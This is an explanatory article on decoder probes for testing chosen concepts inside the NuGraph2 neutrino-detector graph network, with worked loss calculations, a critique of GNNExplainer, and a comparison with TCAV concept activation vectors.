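# Decoder Probes for Testing Chosen Concepts Inside a Neural Network

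## What a probe is, and the network this method was built for

A decoder probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the internal values of a trained neural network. Its prediction error measures how well those values support a distinction the researcher chooses, which need not be among the network's output labels. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name and the procedure in work on NuGraph2, a network that classifies the traces particles leave in neutrino detectors.

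A probe is useful when, for example, a network mislabels a muon's trace as a proton's. The network turns detector readings into a label through several rounds of arithmetic, and the label doesn't show what happened in those rounds. An engineer would want to know whether the muon could be told from a proton after the second round, and whether a later round blurred the difference. The answers would give the engineer some idea whether to add rounds, remove a few, or look for the fault in the input data.

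Each round takes in lists of numbers and puts out new ones. An input's representation at a given stage is the list of numbers the network holds for it there. A stage is any place in the computation where someone can read out the representations, such as the end of a layer. In a network that works on graphs, every node has its own representation. A list of 64 numbers marks a point in a 64-dimensional space, and a latent space is the space in which one stage's representations are points.

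### From a list of numbers to a loss

A classifier uses a list of numbers to choose among classes. The simplest kind has a set of weights for each class. It computes each class's score by multiplying the numbers by that class's weights, then adding the products and a constant.

Suppose that a detector signal has the representation (1, 2) and that the classes are muon, proton and electron. Let the weights be (0, 1) for muon, (1, 0) for proton and (−2, 1) for electron, with all constants zero. The scores are then 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax converts scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

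p(class) = e^score(class) / (sum of e^score over all classes)

Here the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Cross-entropy is a loss that measures how far a prediction is from the truth. For one example, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the signal came from a muon and 2.41 if it came from an electron. Assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 1.10 with three classes and 1.61 with five, so 1.61 is a useful baseline for a five-class problem. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over many examples stops falling.

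### Fitting the probe

Language researchers were already fitting classifiers to word vectors in 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to image networks, layer by layer, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

The procedure is short. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that none of its weights can change. Run labelled examples through it and store the representation h of each one at the chosen stage. Then fit a single layer,

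p = softmax(W h + b),

by finding the weights W and constants b that make the average cross-entropy as small as possible. Finally, compute the loss on examples that played no part in the fit.

That last step guards against memorisation. The risk was extreme when Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3, an image network whose first layers hold a few million numbers per picture, so they fitted their probes to a random subset of those numbers. Finding the best weights is comparatively easy. With a single layer, softmax and cross-entropy, the problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a false minimum.

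A linear probe measures how easily a linear model can pick out a distinction, not how much information is present. This is why a probe can do better on a network's later stages, even though they are computed entirely from the input and cannot contain information that the input lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, printed once as an image and once as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but nobody could recognize the lion from it in time to run away. A stronger probe, with several layers of its own, may recover a distinction that the network has left too tangled for a linear probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) makes the same point when it describes probing as a standard tool. In physics, *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics* (2026) uses a linear probe, attaching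 a single linear layer to frozen 128-number vectors, one for each reconstructed particle.

In Belinkov's notation, f is the original network and f_l(x) is its representation of an input x at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and the investigator fits and scores g on a dataset of pairs (x, z). The score therefore depends on g and the probing dataset, as well as on f and the data that trained f. A low probe loss shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it, but does not show that the network uses it.

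### NuGraph2

Aurisano, Hewes and colleagues (2024, *NuGraph2*) designed their network for liquid-argon detectors and trained it on public data from one of them, MicroBooNE at Fermilab near Chicago. The detector measures 2.6 by 2.3 by 10.4 metres, with 85 tonnes of argon in the active volume and over 8,200 sense wires spaced 3 millimetres apart (Grizzi, Voetberg and colleagues, 2025, *NuGraph2 with Context-Aware Inputs*). The training data overlay simulated neutrino interactions on recordings that MicroBooNE made while the neutrino beam was off, so the cosmic-ray background is real.

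A charged particle crossing the argon knocks electrons loose, and an electric field pulls them towards three planes of wires. The wires are vertical in one plane and tilted 60 degrees to either side in the other two. Software fits bell curves to the pulses on each wire, and each fitted curve is a hit, the record of one energy deposit. Four numbers describe a hit: its wire, its time, the area under the curve (which represents the charge collected) and the curve's width.

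Each plane thus gives a flat picture of the event, wire number against time, and the hits in that picture become the nodes of a graph. Delaunay triangulation supplies the edges by joining the hits into triangles so that the circle through any triangle's corners has no other hit inside it. Most edges are short, but an isolated hit may become a hub with edges to every hit along a distant track. None of these edges represents anything physical, which will be important below.

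The three pictures need to be linked because any one of them can be misleading. For example, a long muon track at a shallow angle to the wires of one plane can look in that plane like the shorter, denser track of a proton. A separate algorithm therefore groups hits from different planes that seem to come from the same point in space, and the graph gains a "nexus" node for each group, connected to its hits. Nexus nodes carry no measurements, but they make the labels much more consistent across planes. Aurisano and colleagues found that the labels of the hits attached to each nexus node agreed in 94.8% of cases, compared with 67.4% for a version of the network without the nexus.

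An encoder first turns the four measurements of each hit into a longer representation. NuGraph2 keeps this representation in five blocks, one for each particle class, each with its own weights. Aurisano and colleagues chose 64 features as the nominal size because larger sizes used more memory for little gain, but Grizzi and colleagues give 128 for the same network.

Then comes message passing, the repeated step in which each node updates its representation from those of its neighbours. Within a plane, the update for hit *i* has two parts:

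m_i = sum over neighbours j of φ_m(x_i, x_j, e_ij)

new representation of i = φ_p(m_i, x_i)

Here x is a hit's current representation with the four original measurements attached again, φ_m and φ_p are small trained networks, and e_ij is a set of attention weights that scale each class block's contribution to the message. These weights also let some information cross between blocks. The second half of the step sends the hits' features to the nexus nodes, mixes information from the different planes there, and returns the result to the hits. NuGraph2 performs the step five times. A hit's representation reflects its immediate neighbours after the first step, and by the fifth it can reflect hits five edges away in its own plane and information from the other two planes.

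Two output layers, the decoders, read the final representations. The filter decoder joins the five blocks and computes from them the probability that a hit belongs to the neutrino interaction and not to the background. The semantic decoder assigns one of five particle classes, which Nayak, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptive Graph Neural Networks for Neutrino Experiments*, define by the particle that caused the hit:

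| Class | Source of the hit | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| MIP (minimum ionizing particle) | Muon or charged pion | Track with little charge per hit |
| HIP (highly ionizing particle) | Proton | Track with more charge per hit |
| Shower | Primary electron or photon | Branching cascade |
| Michel | Electron from the decay of a stopped muon | Short track at the end of a muon's |
| Diffuse | Low-energy particle | Small, scattered deposits |

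The filter decoder is right for about 98% of hits and the semantic decoder for about 95%. The semantic decoder does best on MIP and worst on Michel electrons, the rarest class.

The semantic decoder computes each of its five scores from the matching block alone (the MIP score from the MIP block, for example), then applies softmax to the scores. Voetberg and colleagues modelled their probes on this decoder, but they describe each probe as a single fully connected layer, which can also use the HIP block when it scores MIP. With 64 features per block, the decoder needs 325 adjustable numbers and the fully connected layer needs 1,605. This extra freedom might let a probe do somewhat better than NuGraph2's own decoder on the same representations.

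### The trouble with GNNExplainer

NuGraph2's accuracy varies widely between events, which an average doesn't show. In a simple event with one muon and one proton, Aurisano and colleagues counted 6 wrong particle labels among 777 hits from the neutrino interaction. In a crowded event with five protons and several pions, they counted 477 wrong labels among 1,657 hits, and the errors included the entire track of the primary muon. To find where such failures come from, Voetberg and colleagues first tried an existing tool.

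*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) is a method for finding the part of a graph that matters to a prediction. It places an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 on every edge and tunes the weights by gradient descent to keep as little of the graph as possible while preserving the network's prediction. On graphs of molecules, it picked out recognisable chemical groups. Voetberg and colleagues extended it to six sets of weights, one for the edges within each plane and one for the edges between each plane and the nexus. They ran it in eight variants: a basic one, one for each particle class, and one each for correctly and incorrectly labelled hits.

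*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines two scores for judging an explanation. Fidelity+ is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the part of the graph that the explanation marks as important, and Fidelity− is the drop after keeping only that part. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. In the survey's tests, with 30% of the input marked as important, GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 across six datasets, and its Fidelity− ranged from about zero to 0.53.

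For NuGraph2, both scores lay between 0.948 and 0.962 in all eight variants. Deleting the chosen edges ruined the prediction, and so did keeping only them. The scores come from a single, badly mislabelled event, but the picture of its edges looks equally unhelpful, with nearly uniform importance throughout. The result cannot have completely surprised the team, since *NuGraph AI IF Jamboree* (June 2024), a set of slides, already lists GNNExplainer among the standard tools that "struggle with our network".

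Voetberg and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the triangulation supplies so many edges that no small set is decisive. They tested this by removing edges. With at most 20 edges per hit, the network performed as well as before. With at most 12, which removed about 13% of the edges in most graphs, it did only very slightly worse. This shows that the graph has spare edges, but I would expect spare edges to produce a low Fidelity+, because the remaining edges should be able to replace the deleted ones. Here Fidelity+ was very high. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) suggests another possible cause. Deleting part of a graph can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may collapse for that reason alone. The edge-removal test does not rule this out, since it removed a modest share of the edges and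 deliberately kept both long and short ones.

GNNExplainer's second drawback for this purpose is that it explains one graph at a time, so an investigator who wants to know how the network treats tracks in general would have to pick examples and hope they are typical. A probe avoids both problems because it reads the representations of the hits directly, regardless of what the edges mean, and its loss is an average over many events.

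### NuGraph3

Development has since moved to the successor that *NuGraph3* (Hewes, June 2026) describes. In this hierarchical network, hits feed into nodes for whole particles, which feed into a node for the whole interaction, and information also flows back down. NuGraph3 removes background with 98% efficiency and labels hits by particle type with 90% efficiency. Its labeling efficiency is lower than NuGraph2's, but the task is harder because muon, pion, kaon and hadron replace MIP and HIP. NuGraph3 also groups hits into particles, scoring 0.76 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement with the true grouping. Several experiments, including MicroBooNE, ICARUS and DUNE, use NuGraph2 and NuGraph3.

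NuGraph3 was still being actively developed in November 2026, when Nayak and colleagues tested a version with about 159,000 parameters on deliberately distorted data. Rescaling the charge and width of the hits lowered the semantic score from 0.89 to 0.68. Training the network to form similar representations of original and distorted data brought the score back up to 0.83.

The new hierarchy would let probes test more concepts directly. NuGraph2 makes predictions only about hits, and Grizzi and colleagues call its lack of particle-level and event-level representations a limitation. A probe on NuGraph2 can therefore test directly whether a hit belongs to a track, but to test whether an event contains a Michel electron, it would first have to combine the representations of all the event's hits. One could attach a probe to NuGraph3's particle and event nodes, but neither Hewes nor Nayak and colleagues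 report doing so.

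## A concept as a subset of data and a loss

To probe a network for tracks, researchers first need to define "track" in a form a computer can score. Voetberg and colleagues define a concept as a subset of the data and a way to measure performance on it. An older method, which inspired theirs, defines a concept by a collection of examples.

Defining a concept this way means choosing which examples count, what the probe must tell apart among them, and how to score its errors. For tracks, every hit counts, because a good track-finder also has to recognise hits that don't belong to a track. The probe must separate MIP and HIP hits from shower, Michel and diffuse hits. The score could be the share of hits it classifies correctly, or it could be cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the probe was. Changing any of these choices gives a different concept. For example, if only track hits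 count and the probe must separate MIP from HIP, the loss measures how well it can tell muons and pions from protons, and no longer measures how well it can find tracks.

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) requires the features that a probe predicts to be independent of the system under study. NuGraph2's concepts only partly meet this requirement. Whether a muon or a proton left a track is a fact about the simulated particles, but the network's designers also trained it to predict this fact.

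### The three losses

Let p_MIP, p_HIP, p_shower, p_Michel and p_diffuse be a probe's output probabilities for one hit. All three concept losses are variants of cross-entropy.

Track detection merges classes. MIP and HIP become one class, the other three become another, and the loss for a hit is

L_track = −ln(p_MIP + p_HIP) if the hit is MIP or HIP

L_track = −ln(p_shower + p_Michel + p_diffuse) if it is not

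Voetberg and colleagues specify how to merge the true labels (1 for MIP or HIP, 0 for anything else) but not how to merge the five predicted probabilities. The natural reading is to add the MIP and HIP probabilities, since a hit has only one true class. Picking the most likely class first and then merging can give a different answer. For example, if a hit has probabilities of 0.30 for MIP, 0.30 for HIP and 0.40 for shower, this second method would count it as not a track because shower is the most likely class, even though the probabilities for the two track classes add up to 0.60.

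Track separation restricts the data. Only true MIP and HIP hits count, and the loss is

L_sep = −ln(p_true / (p_MIP + p_HIP))

where p_true is the probability of the hit's true class. Dividing by the sum rescales the two track probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the other three drop out.

The Michel concept singles out one class. Only true Michel hits count, and the loss is

L_Michel = −ln p_Michel

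In each case the score is the average over the hits that count. The last column of this table gives the loss of a probe that knows nothing and assigns every class a probability of 0.2:

| Concept | Hits that count | Distinction | Loss with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track detection | All | MIP or HIP against the rest | 0.92 for a track hit, 0.51 for any other |
| Track separation | MIP and HIP | MIP against HIP | 0.69 |
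| Michel | Michel | Michel against the other four | 1.61 |

Because these baselines differ, raw losses from different concepts aren't comparable. A loss of 0.6 would be poor for track separation and fairly good for Michel hits.

Track detection and track separation test different physics. Muons and protons both leave lines of hits, so detection depends mainly on the pattern of neighbouring hits. The two particles differ in track length and charge, and charge is one of the four input features of each hit. A probe might therefore separate MIP from HIP fairly well before the network has passed any messages. The two losses also measure different mistakes. Aurisano and colleagues found that NuGraph2 labels 4.7% of true HIP hits as MIP. This confusion would raise the separation loss but barely change the detection loss.

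The formulas also define "track" by the conventions of the labels, which don't quite match the ordinary sense of the word. A Michel electron leaves a short track, yet its hits count as "not track" here. A photon can start a shower by turning into an electron and a positron, which look like a track until they set off a cascade. In one event, NuGraph2 labelled the start of such a shower as MIP. Aurisano and colleagues call this technically correct as physics, but the true label is shower, so a probe that gave the same answer would incur a loss.

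### How the losses add up

Suppose that a proton left a certain hit and that the probe gives it these probabilities:

| MIP | HIP | Shower | Michel | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The two track classes have a combined probability of 0.85, so the track-detection loss is −ln 0.85 = 0.163. Within those two classes, HIP has a share of 0.55/0.85 = 0.647, so the separation loss is −ln 0.647 = 0.435. The ordinary five-class cross-entropy for this hit is −ln 0.55 = 0.598, which equals the sum of the other two losses.

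This follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability that a hit is HIP equals the probability that it belongs to a track, multiplied by the probability that it is HIP given that it belongs to a track. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

−ln p_HIP = −ln(p_MIP + p_HIP) − ln(p_HIP / (p_MIP + p_HIP))

Separation accounts for 73% of the loss on this hit. The probe predicts a track with fairly high confidence, but predicts which kind of track with much lower confidence.

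The loss splits the same way for hits outside the track classes. If the hit in the example had come from a shower, the detection loss would be −ln 0.15 = 1.897. Picking out shower from the three remaining classes would add −ln(0.05/0.15) = 1.099, for a total of −ln 0.05 = 2.996.

Over a whole dataset, the parts need weights, because the question "MIP or HIP?" arises only for track hits:

average total loss = average L_track + (share of track hits) × (average L_sep) + (share of other hits) × (average L_other)

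Here L_other is the loss for telling shower, Michel and diffuse hits apart. Suppose that 80% of the hits belong to tracks and that the three average losses are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The total is then 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.21. The probe does far worse at telling the non-track classes apart than at separating MIP from HIP, but both add 0.08 to the total because track hits are four times as common. This is a good reason to compute concept losses, since the total can be low even when the probe does badly on a distinction that affects few hits.

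Voetberg and colleagues did not include L_other among their concepts, and the Michel loss cannot replace it. The Michel loss is the whole five-class loss of the Michel hits, so it overlaps with track detection. For example, a Michel hit with a Michel probability of 0.40 and a combined track probability of 0.50 has a Michel loss of 0.916, of which 0.693 is track-detection loss and 0.223 comes from confusion with showers and diffuse deposits. If the Michel loss falls from one stage to the next, the probe may simply have become better at ruling out tracks.

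An investigator could also divide the total by first asking whether a hit is MIP, then whether it is HIP, and so on. Any branching series of two-way questions works if each branch ends in a single class. Five classes always require four questions, which can be arranged in 105 ways. The total is the same for every arrangement, but losses taken from different arrangements generally do not add up to it.

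Neither term in the chain rule's sum can be negative, so the track-detection loss can never exceed the five-class loss on the same hits. Any probe that predicts the five labels confidently and accurately must therefore detect tracks well too. A low track loss is unsurprising at NuGraph2's final stage, where the model's own decoder predicts about 95% of the labels correctly. The loss is more informative at earlier stages, because neither of NuGraph2's decoders takes the representations there as input.

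### Counting the possible concepts

There are 15 ways to divide five classes into two groups. Five of them set one class against the other four, and ten set a pair against the remaining three. If some classes may be left out of the question, each class can go into group A, group B or neither, which gives 3^5 = 243 assignments. In 63 of these, at least one group is empty. The other 180 count every question twice, since swapping A and B changes nothing, so there are 90 different questions. Allowing three or more groups raises the number to 171.

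Track detection is one of the 15 questions that use all the classes, and track separation is one of the ten that distinguish one class from another. The Michel loss is not among the 90 questions, because all the hits it counts belong to one group.

One probe with five outputs can answer all of these questions, because each requires only sums and ratios of the same five probabilities. An investigator would need to fit six probes, one for each stage (after the encoder and after each of the five message-passing steps), instead of 540 with a separate probe for each question and stage.

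Few of the 90 questions would interest a physicist. Comparing HIP and diffuse hits with MIP and shower hits, for example, seems unlikely to teach anyone much. NuGraph2's known errors are a better guide to choosing questions. Aurisano and colleagues found that it labels 11% of true Michel hits as shower and 10% as diffuse, so testing Michel against those two classes, with tracks left out, would be useful. MIP against Michel is another good candidate, since a Michel electron always appears at the end of a muon's track.

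These counts cover only questions about labels. Investigators have much more freedom in choosing which examples to include. For instance, they could test track separation only in crowded events. An example can also be a whole event instead of a single hit. Grizzi and colleagues gave NuGraph2 an extra decoder to predict whether an event contained any Michel electron. They first combined each event's hit representations into one fixed-length list using sums, maxima, minima and means, but different events could end up with similar lists. An event-level probe might therefore perform poorly because of how the hit representations were combined, rather than because of the representations themselves.

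### Training the probes

Voetberg and colleagues give each of their single-layer probes five outputs, one for each particle class, whatever the concept.

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the aim of a study should determine how powerful its probe is. An investigator who only wants to know whether a feature is recoverable can use a probe of any complexity. If the question is whether later parts of a network could easily use the feature, the probe should process the representation the way those parts do. A single-layer probe does this well at NuGraph2's final stage, because the semantic decoder is itself one linear layer followed by softmax. It is a rougher match at earlier stages, where the next step is message passing, which applies a nonlinear function (the hyperbolic tangent) after most of its linear layers.

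Voetberg and colleagues trained the probes on a random subset of NuGraph2's training data, using k-fold cross-validation. This method divides the data into k equal parts and fits the probe k times, each time leaving out a different part and computing the loss on it. They do not report k or the size of the subset.

They then take "the mean loss of the best performing probe". If this refers to the best of the k fits, the result is somewhat optimistic, because a fit can score best just by having an easy test part. Averaging over all k fits would avoid this problem, and the spread between them would indicate how large a difference between two stages must be to be meaningful.

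The split between fitting and test data also matters. After message passing, a hit's representation contains information from its neighbours, so two adjacent hits on one track may have very similar representations. If one is in the fitting data and the other in the test data, the test is too easy. Keeping all the hits of an event on the same side of the split removes most of this problem, but Voetberg and colleagues don't say whether they did so.

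Holding out some of these events would prevent a probe from memorising their labels, but NuGraph2 had already made 80 passes through the same events in training and may have fitted its representations to those labels. The probes might then do better on these events than on new ones. Voetberg and colleagues used reserved validation data to measure how well the classes cluster, and it would have been safer to use that data for the probes too.

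### The problem with a single class

The definition of a concept runs into trouble when all the examples that count belong to one class. Suppose someone trains a probe by minimising the Michel loss alone. Every hit that affects the loss is a Michel hit, so the right answer is always "Michel". The probe can ignore the representation by setting all its weights to zero. If the constant for Michel is 10 and the other constants are zero, then

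p_Michel = e^10 / (e^10 + 4) = 0.9998

for every hit, and the loss is 0.0002. A larger constant brings it as close to zero as anyone likes. Such a probe would score just as well on random numbers as on NuGraph2's representations. Track detection and track separation don't have this weakness, because each has two possible answers among the hits that count.

The Michel loss is informative if the probe was trained on all five classes. At the minimum of ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's constant is zero. For Michel, this derivative is the average predicted probability of Michel minus the share of hits that are Michel, so the Michel probabilities must add up to the number of Michel hits in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hits are Michel. If those 100 hits have an average Michel probability of 0.7, they account for 70 of the total of 100. That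 leaves 30 for the other 9,900 hits, an average of about 0.003. The probe can raise the average probability for true Michel hits only by lowering it for other hits, which requires a representation that distinguishes them.

This guarantee depends on the loss used in training. Giving Michel hits ten times the normal weight multiplies an ideal probe's odds for Michel by ten. For a Michel hit, a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.81 and the loss drops from 1.20 to 0.21, even though the representation hasn't changed. Aurisano and colleagues saw a similar effect when training NuGraph2 itself. Weighting cross-entropy by the inverse of each class's frequency helped the network find more of the rare hits but also produced more false identifications, so they used Recall Loss instead. Voetberg and colleagues don't mention class weights for their probes, but Michel losses from different stages are comparable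 only if the weights were the same throughout.

Even with a well-trained probe, the Michel loss leaves out false alarms because it is computed only on true Michel hits. NuGraph2 labels only 0.65% of true MIP hits as Michel, but MIP hits are so common that these errors make up 26% of its Michel predictions.

An obvious fix is to test Michel against the rest, which adds a loss of −ln(1 − p_Michel) for every other hit. Grizzi and colleagues gave NuGraph2 an extra decoder that labelled each hit Michel or non-Michel. Unlike a probe's loss, this decoder's loss also trained the network, which they hoped would improve its representations. They later tried an event-level Michel decoder and one that predicted the mix of classes in each event. The last of these worked best, but even with it NuGraph2 labelled particles slightly less accurately than before. This is evidence against using the task to improve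 training, but it doesn't count against using the loss as a measurement.

However, an average over all hits can hide poor performance on Michel hits, because they are so rare. Aurisano and colleagues' error rates imply very roughly 60 MIP hits for every Michel hit. If 1% of all hits are Michel, a probe that gives every hit a Michel probability of 0.01 has learned only how rare Michel hits are, yet its average loss is just 0.056. Averaged separately, its loss is 4.61 on Michel hits and 0.01 on the others. For a rare class, it is therefore better to report both averages.

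### Training with the concept loss or only scoring with it

Voetberg and colleagues do not state whether they trained the probes with the concept losses or used those losses only to score them. They describe the custom loss as a way to measure how accurately the network has learned a concept, which suggests they used it only for scoring. But they describe the training right after listing the losses and call the results "concept probes", which suggests they trained a separate probe for each concept.

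The Michel probes most likely learned from all five classes, with the Michel loss used only to score them. Voetberg and colleagues report relatively poor accuracy for Michel classification and a loss that declines gradually over the message-passing steps. If a probe had been trained on the Michel loss alone, its loss should have been close to zero at every stage.

The answer also affects track separation. The formula that Voetberg and colleagues give selects the MIP and HIP hits but does not rescale their probabilities. For the proton hit above, the formula as written gives the full five-class loss of 0.598, whereas rescaling gives 0.435. Yet they describe this concept as independent of how well the two classes are distinguished from the others, which is true only of the rescaled loss.

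If Voetberg and colleagues trained a probe on the separation loss, the discrepancy hardly matters, because a probe trained only on MIP and HIP hits soon gives the other three classes almost no probability, and the two versions of the loss become nearly equal. If they trained on all five classes and used the separation loss only for scoring, the literal version includes the track-detection error of every track hit. Its curve would partly repeat the curve for track detection, so similar shapes would be weak evidence that the network develops both concepts at the same pace. They have published their code on GitHub as XNuGraph, so anyone who repeats the study can check which version they ran.

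### Background hits

None of the five classes covers hits from cosmic rays or noise. In the slides *NuGraph*, Cerati (2024) describes the semantic decoder's task as classifying only the hits that the neutrino interaction produced. A probe modelled on this decoder has no output for these background hits either. Voetberg and colleagues don't say whether they removed such hits before training and scoring their probes.

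For track separation and the Michel concept, this doesn't change which hits count, because both select hits by their true class. Track detection is more vulnerable because its formula assigns 0 to every hit that is not MIP or HIP. Any background hits left in the data would therefore count as "not track", even though many of them come from cosmic-ray muons, which do leave tracks. Aurisano and colleagues describe an event in which a cosmic track crosses the neutrino interaction, and NuGraph2's semantic decoder correctly identifies the cosmic hits as MIP-like.

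A probe that did the same, giving a cosmic muon's hit a 95% chance of belonging to a track, would have a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.00 on that hit. The event that Aurisano and colleagues describe has 3,138 hits, of which 1,069 are background. If 300 of the background hits had a loss of 3.00, they would add 0.29 to the event's average loss, nearly twice the track-detection loss of the proton hit in the worked example. A better representation of tracks could then make the score worse.

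Leaving out the background would solve this but would limit the concept to hits from the neutrino interaction. Another option is to make background a sixth class, as Voetberg and colleagues do when they measure clustering. A probe with six outputs could test whether the network distinguishes a cosmic muon from one that a neutrino produced. The number of possible two-group questions would also rise from 90 to 301.

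## Concepts given by example instead of by a loss

An investigator who wants to know whether an image network recognises stripes can't write a concept loss for them if the pictures have no stripe labels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues instead define a concept by a set of example pictures. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), inspired decoder probes, and Voetberg and colleagues explain their own concepts by analogy with TCAV's standard example, the stripes of a zebra.

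### From example pictures to a score

TCAV starts with two sets of pictures, one of striped things and one chosen at random. The investigator fits an ordinary linear probe to separate the two sets by their representations at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the probe's flat boundary in the latent space, pointing towards the striped side.

The next step tests whether the direction affects a prediction. Let h be the representation of a zebra picture x, let z(h) be the network's zebra score before softmax, and let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The picture's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which the zebra score rises as h moves along v:

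S(x) = limit of [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε as ε goes to 0 = ∇z(h) · v

The gradient ∇z(h) lists how fast the score changes with each number in h. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose a layer holds two numbers per picture and v is (0.6, 0.8). A zebra picture with gradient (2, −1) then has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and another with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

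The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra pictures)

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.80. A score near 1 means a small step towards stripes nearly always raises the zebra score, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The size of the sensitivities doesn't matter, so 80 tiny increases and 20 large decreases would also give 0.80.

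Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, a CAV for dots had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

This test is easy to pass. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would pass. The test also can't detect a bias in the concept's own examples, because these stay the same in every run. If most of the striped pictures show clothing, all 500 CAVs will partly point towards clothing.

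Counting only signs can also make the TCAV score vary between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because the true sensitivity for some pictures is about zero and a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. They recommend averaging the score over several runs of modest size.

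In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) prefer to use all the pictures for a single CAV and to replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0, while 0.4 still counts as practically 1. A decoder probe's concept loss does not need this smoothing, because cross-entropy already changes smoothly with the probe's weights.

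### Tests on photographs and eye scans

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Other results revealed biases, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried.

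The TCAV paper also reports how accurately the linear classifiers recognised each concept at each layer on held-out pictures. Accuracy was high for colours throughout the network, while for objects and people it rose in the later layers. This by-product of TCAV is its closest counterpart to a decoder probe's results, because it measures layer by layer how readable a concept is and involves no gradient.

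To check TCAV scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture. In the others, a random word replaced the correct caption with some probability, up to 100%. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. Its accuracy on pictures without captions approximately measured how much it relied on the picture.

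For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and TCAV gave the picture a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This check is imperfect because a network that used both the picture and the caption could also do well without captions.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to networks trained with 0% and 100% caption noise. They answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against relying on saliency maps for this question, but weaker evidence that TCAV helps people, since no participant had to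 interpret a TCAV score.

Finally, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight. TCAV had suggested a plausible cause of the error, but the team did not change the network to see whether the error went away.

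### Examples compared with labels

Voetberg and colleagues describe the custom loss as the key difference between their method and TCAV, but for a two-way question the methods are more alike than this suggests. Track detection, like TCAV, divides the data into examples of the concept (MIP and HIP hits) and counterexamples (all other hits). It sorts them by applying a rule to existing labels, whereas in TCAV a person chooses pictures.

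The rule defines the concept exactly, so anyone with the same data will get the same set of track hits, including untypical ones that a person might not think to pick. A set of examples, by contrast, defines the concept as whatever separates those examples from the other set. For example, when Kim and colleagues made a CAV from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

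Examples can define a concept that no label records. NuGraph2's data have no class for hits where two tracks cross, but a physicist could pick out 50 of them by eye. Crossings are more common in crowded events, though, so the classifier might learn to recognise crowding instead. Voetberg and colleagues acknowledge that more arbitrary concepts may need extra labels. Once someone has marked hits as "crossing" or "not crossing", a concept loss can use those marks just as well as TCAV can.

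The counterexamples matter as much as the examples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) made CAVs for the signs that doctors look for in skin lesions. With random pictures as counterexamples, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. With pictures in which a doctor had marked the sign as absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAVs became harder to interpret. The CAV for regular blood vessels now resembled the one for irregular blood vessels more than any other, perhaps because both had the same counterexamples, and each may have come to mean "blood vessels are visible". Writing a concept loss requires specifying the counterexamples, which makes such a choice easier to notice. TCAV can also use specified counterexamples. Kim and colleagues describe relative CAVs, which separate stripes from dots and meshes instead of from random pictures, much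 as track separation compares MIP only with HIP.

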